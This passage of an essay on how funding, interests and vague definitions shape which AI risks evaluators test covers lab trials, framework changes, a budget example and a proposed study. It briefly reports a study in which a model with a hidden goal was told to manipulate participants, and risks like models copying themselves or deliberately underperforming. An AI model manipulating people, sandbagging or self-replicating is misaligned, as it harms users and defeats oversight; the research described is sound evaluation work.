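Active Site's laboratory trial, by contrast, went ahead even though it was expensive. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, describes funding a large laboratory study of novices with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The description matches Active Site's trial. Both funders had a reason to pay for testing a risk that could kill very large numbers of people. Developers also had a commercial reason, because the result could help them decide how strict their safeguards should be.

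Resources still help to explain why the trial came so late. The researcher who described it for METR blames the delay mainly on the same shortage of organisers that limits further trials. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. It was funded because the risk was serious, but because staff were scarce and the trial was long, its results described models that were already being replaced.

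A grave risk can also go without a full test. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off the list of risks it tests for at every important release and onto a list for further research. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. More money would not have solved this, because OpenAI needed government permission.

### Two companies and one vague risk

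In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change. OpenAI said it did this because persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would keep studying persuasion outside the framework.

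Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new warning threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Both companies could afford to test for manipulation, and the concept was equally vague for both, so neither money nor vagueness explains why they differed. They may have judged the risk differently or had different commercial reasons, but it isn't clear which from their public statements.

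Google DeepMind also showed that researchers can measure a vague concept. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, unlike persuasion by facts and arguments. The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants read information cards that favoured one side of a question. Others discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers instructed the model either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. They measured whether participants changed their beliefs and whether they would commit money to their choice.

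The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but the number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict its success. A program that counted these tactics would cost much less to run than the experiment but would be a poor substitute for it. Results also differed between countries, so a thorough test needs participants in several of them. Even this experiment did not measure the real harm, because the researchers could not ethically cause it.

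The definition therefore removed one obstacle and showed how expensive the next one would be to overcome. Vagueness also comes partly from a shortage of resources, since somebody has to pay for defining the concept.

Law has so far changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its tests. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, as does the EU's code of practice. It sets out three tiers of severity, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Monitoring may be the better way to catch organised propaganda, but OpenAI cannot use it to find out how manipulative a model is before releasing it.

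These few cases suggest that whether a rich developer examines a risk depends mostly on its interests and on how serious it thinks the risk is. Resources have more effect on how, when and how thoroughly it examines the risk. For outside evaluators with little money, resources probably also affect which risks they examine.

### Choosing tests on a fixed budget

Any evaluator with a limited budget has to leave something out. Suppose a team has $300,000 and five tests to choose from. Each test's value is the number of points by which it would improve a decision about releasing a model, and the value of a set of tests is the sum of their individual values.

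| Test | Cost | Value | Value per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | $5,000 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Biology questions | $10,000 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Hacking suite | $60,000 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Persuasion trial | $100,000 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory trial | $250,000 | 120 | 0.48 |

If the team starts with the cheapest test and works upwards, it buys the first four for $175,000 and cannot afford the laboratory trial. It ends up with 98 points and $125,000 unspent. Starting with the best value per dollar gives the same result. After buying the refusal test, the biology questions and the hacking suite, the team has $225,000 left, which is too little for the laboratory trial, so it buys the persuasion trial instead.

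The best choice is the laboratory trial, the biology questions and the refusal test, which together cost $265,000 and are worth 133 points. Both simple rules miss this combination because they select the hacking suite, which leaves too little money for the laboratory trial.

A team with less than $250,000 cannot afford the laboratory trial. If it has at least $175,000, its best choice is to run the four cheaper tests. At $250,000, the best choice becomes the laboratory trial alone, worth 120 points. A small cut in funding can therefore remove a whole kind of evidence. Two teams with $150,000 each could not afford the trial separately but could run it together, much as the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio shared the cost of a real one.

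The answer depends on the values, which are the hardest numbers to estimate. If the laboratory trial were worth less than 85 points, the four cheaper tests would be the better choice. The values also may not be additive, because a very low score on the biology questions could make the laboratory trial unnecessary. If that is possible, the team should spend $10,000 on the questions first and then decide whether to run the trial.

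Choosing by cost is reasonable when a cheap test is accurate enough for the decision, or when its result could show that an expensive test is unnecessary. It is much harder to defend when a team reports the cheap test's result as the answer to a question the test can't settle. At the least, evaluators should say what they left out. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found explicit statements of this kind for only 72.

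### How untested risks can stay untested

A funder who sees no evidence of a risk may conclude that the risk is small and refuse to pay for a test. Without the test, no evidence appears, which seems to confirm the funder's view.

The mistake is to treat a weak or missing test as a thorough one. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous in some way. A test would detect a real danger with probability *d* and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger should fall to:

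0.3 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.3 × *d*)

For a thorough test that detects 90% of real dangers, the result is 4%. For a weak test that detects 20%, it is 26%. With no test, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 30%.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI policy is prone to this mistake. It notes that in 2024 several members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Companies may also have a reason not to look for evidence, since lawyers commonly advise them not to record dangers in writing in case the documents are used against them in court. These examples show people treating a lack of evidence as a reason not to act, but none shows a funder turning down a test because earlier tests had found nothing.

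Under its rules, OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is "measurable", meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. A risk that is hard to measure may therefore be measured less. However, OpenAI also keeps a list of risks that don't yet meet its criteria, such as models copying themselves or deliberately underperforming in tests. It promises to invest in better ways to measure these risks but does not commit to an amount.

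Research on biological risks has not followed the loop so far. High scores on question sets helped attract money for a laboratory trial. Some people worried less after the trial, which was reasonable after a real test if they allowed for its small size. The loop would begin if funders took the result as a reason to stop funding trials, but Active Site has planned another study.

Neglect can also persist when nobody believes a risk is small. The Environmental Protection Agency called its 13 chemicals priorities because so little was known about them, but links to them rose only from 36 a year before the list to 39 a year afterwards. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that researchers keep to familiar substances, established methods and the equipment they already have. Years without testing for an AI risk therefore do not prove that the loop is at work, and there seems to be no documented case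 of the whole loop in AI evaluation.

Funders also cannot treat every untested risk as large. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" over loss of control. Preparing early costs money and may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time to prepare.

Casper and colleagues reply that weak evidence can be a reason to delay limits on what developers may do with their systems, but it is also a reason to require developers to document and assess risks now, because this would produce the missing evidence. Their argument is convincing for inexpensive requirements, such as reporting how much computing power a company uses. It doesn't settle which risks deserve the money for a laboratory trial.

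### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the rival explanations by giving extra resources to some evaluation teams at random. Before the draw, each team would name a decision it wanted to inform and rank ten risks by how much a better test would help. Independent experts would rate how grave and how clearly defined each risk was, and estimate the cost of testing it. A lottery would then place each team in one of four groups:

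- no extra help
- $300,000 to spend freely
- specialist staff and an experienced study manager, worth the same amount
- $300,000, on condition that the developer reviews the results before publication

A year later, reviewers who didn't know which group each team was in would check which risks the team had tested, and whether it had used an adequate test, a weak substitute or too small a sample.

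If money is the main obstacle, teams in the second group should move towards expensive tests of the risks they ranked highest. If the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, the third group should change more than the second. If commercial interests matter, the fourth group can be expected to avoid subjects that might embarrass the developer, even though it has as much money as the second. If vague definitions are the problem, even well-funded teams should fail to measure the risks that the experts rated as poorly defined. If severity alone determines what teams test, those with no extra help should already be testing the most serious risks, whatever the cost.

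Researchers can't assign laws randomly, but they could compare companies before and after a rule takes effect with similar companies that the rule doesn't bind.

The study would be large. Suppose 20% of teams without extra help would adequately test their top-ranked risk, compared with 50% of teams with a grant. By the formula used earlier for the laboratory trial, each group would need about 29 teams, or 116 in all, and the help would cost about $26 million. If grants raised the figure only to 35%, each group would need about 107 teams, and there may not be enough suitable teams.

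A funder with more good applications than money could run a cheaper version by having every applicant rank the risks and then awarding the grants by lottery. This would reveal little about developers, which don't depend on such grants. To study them, a regulator could ask each developer to record, before a release, which tests it considered and why it rejected any.

A small experiment could test the loop. Researchers would show grant-makers the same description of a risk and vary only what they said about earlier testing. Some would read that nobody had tested for it, some that a weak test had found nothing, and some that a thorough test had found nothing. Each would then say how much to spend on the next test. If grant-makers offered about as little for the untested risk as for the thoroughly tested one, they would be making the mistake that starts the loop.
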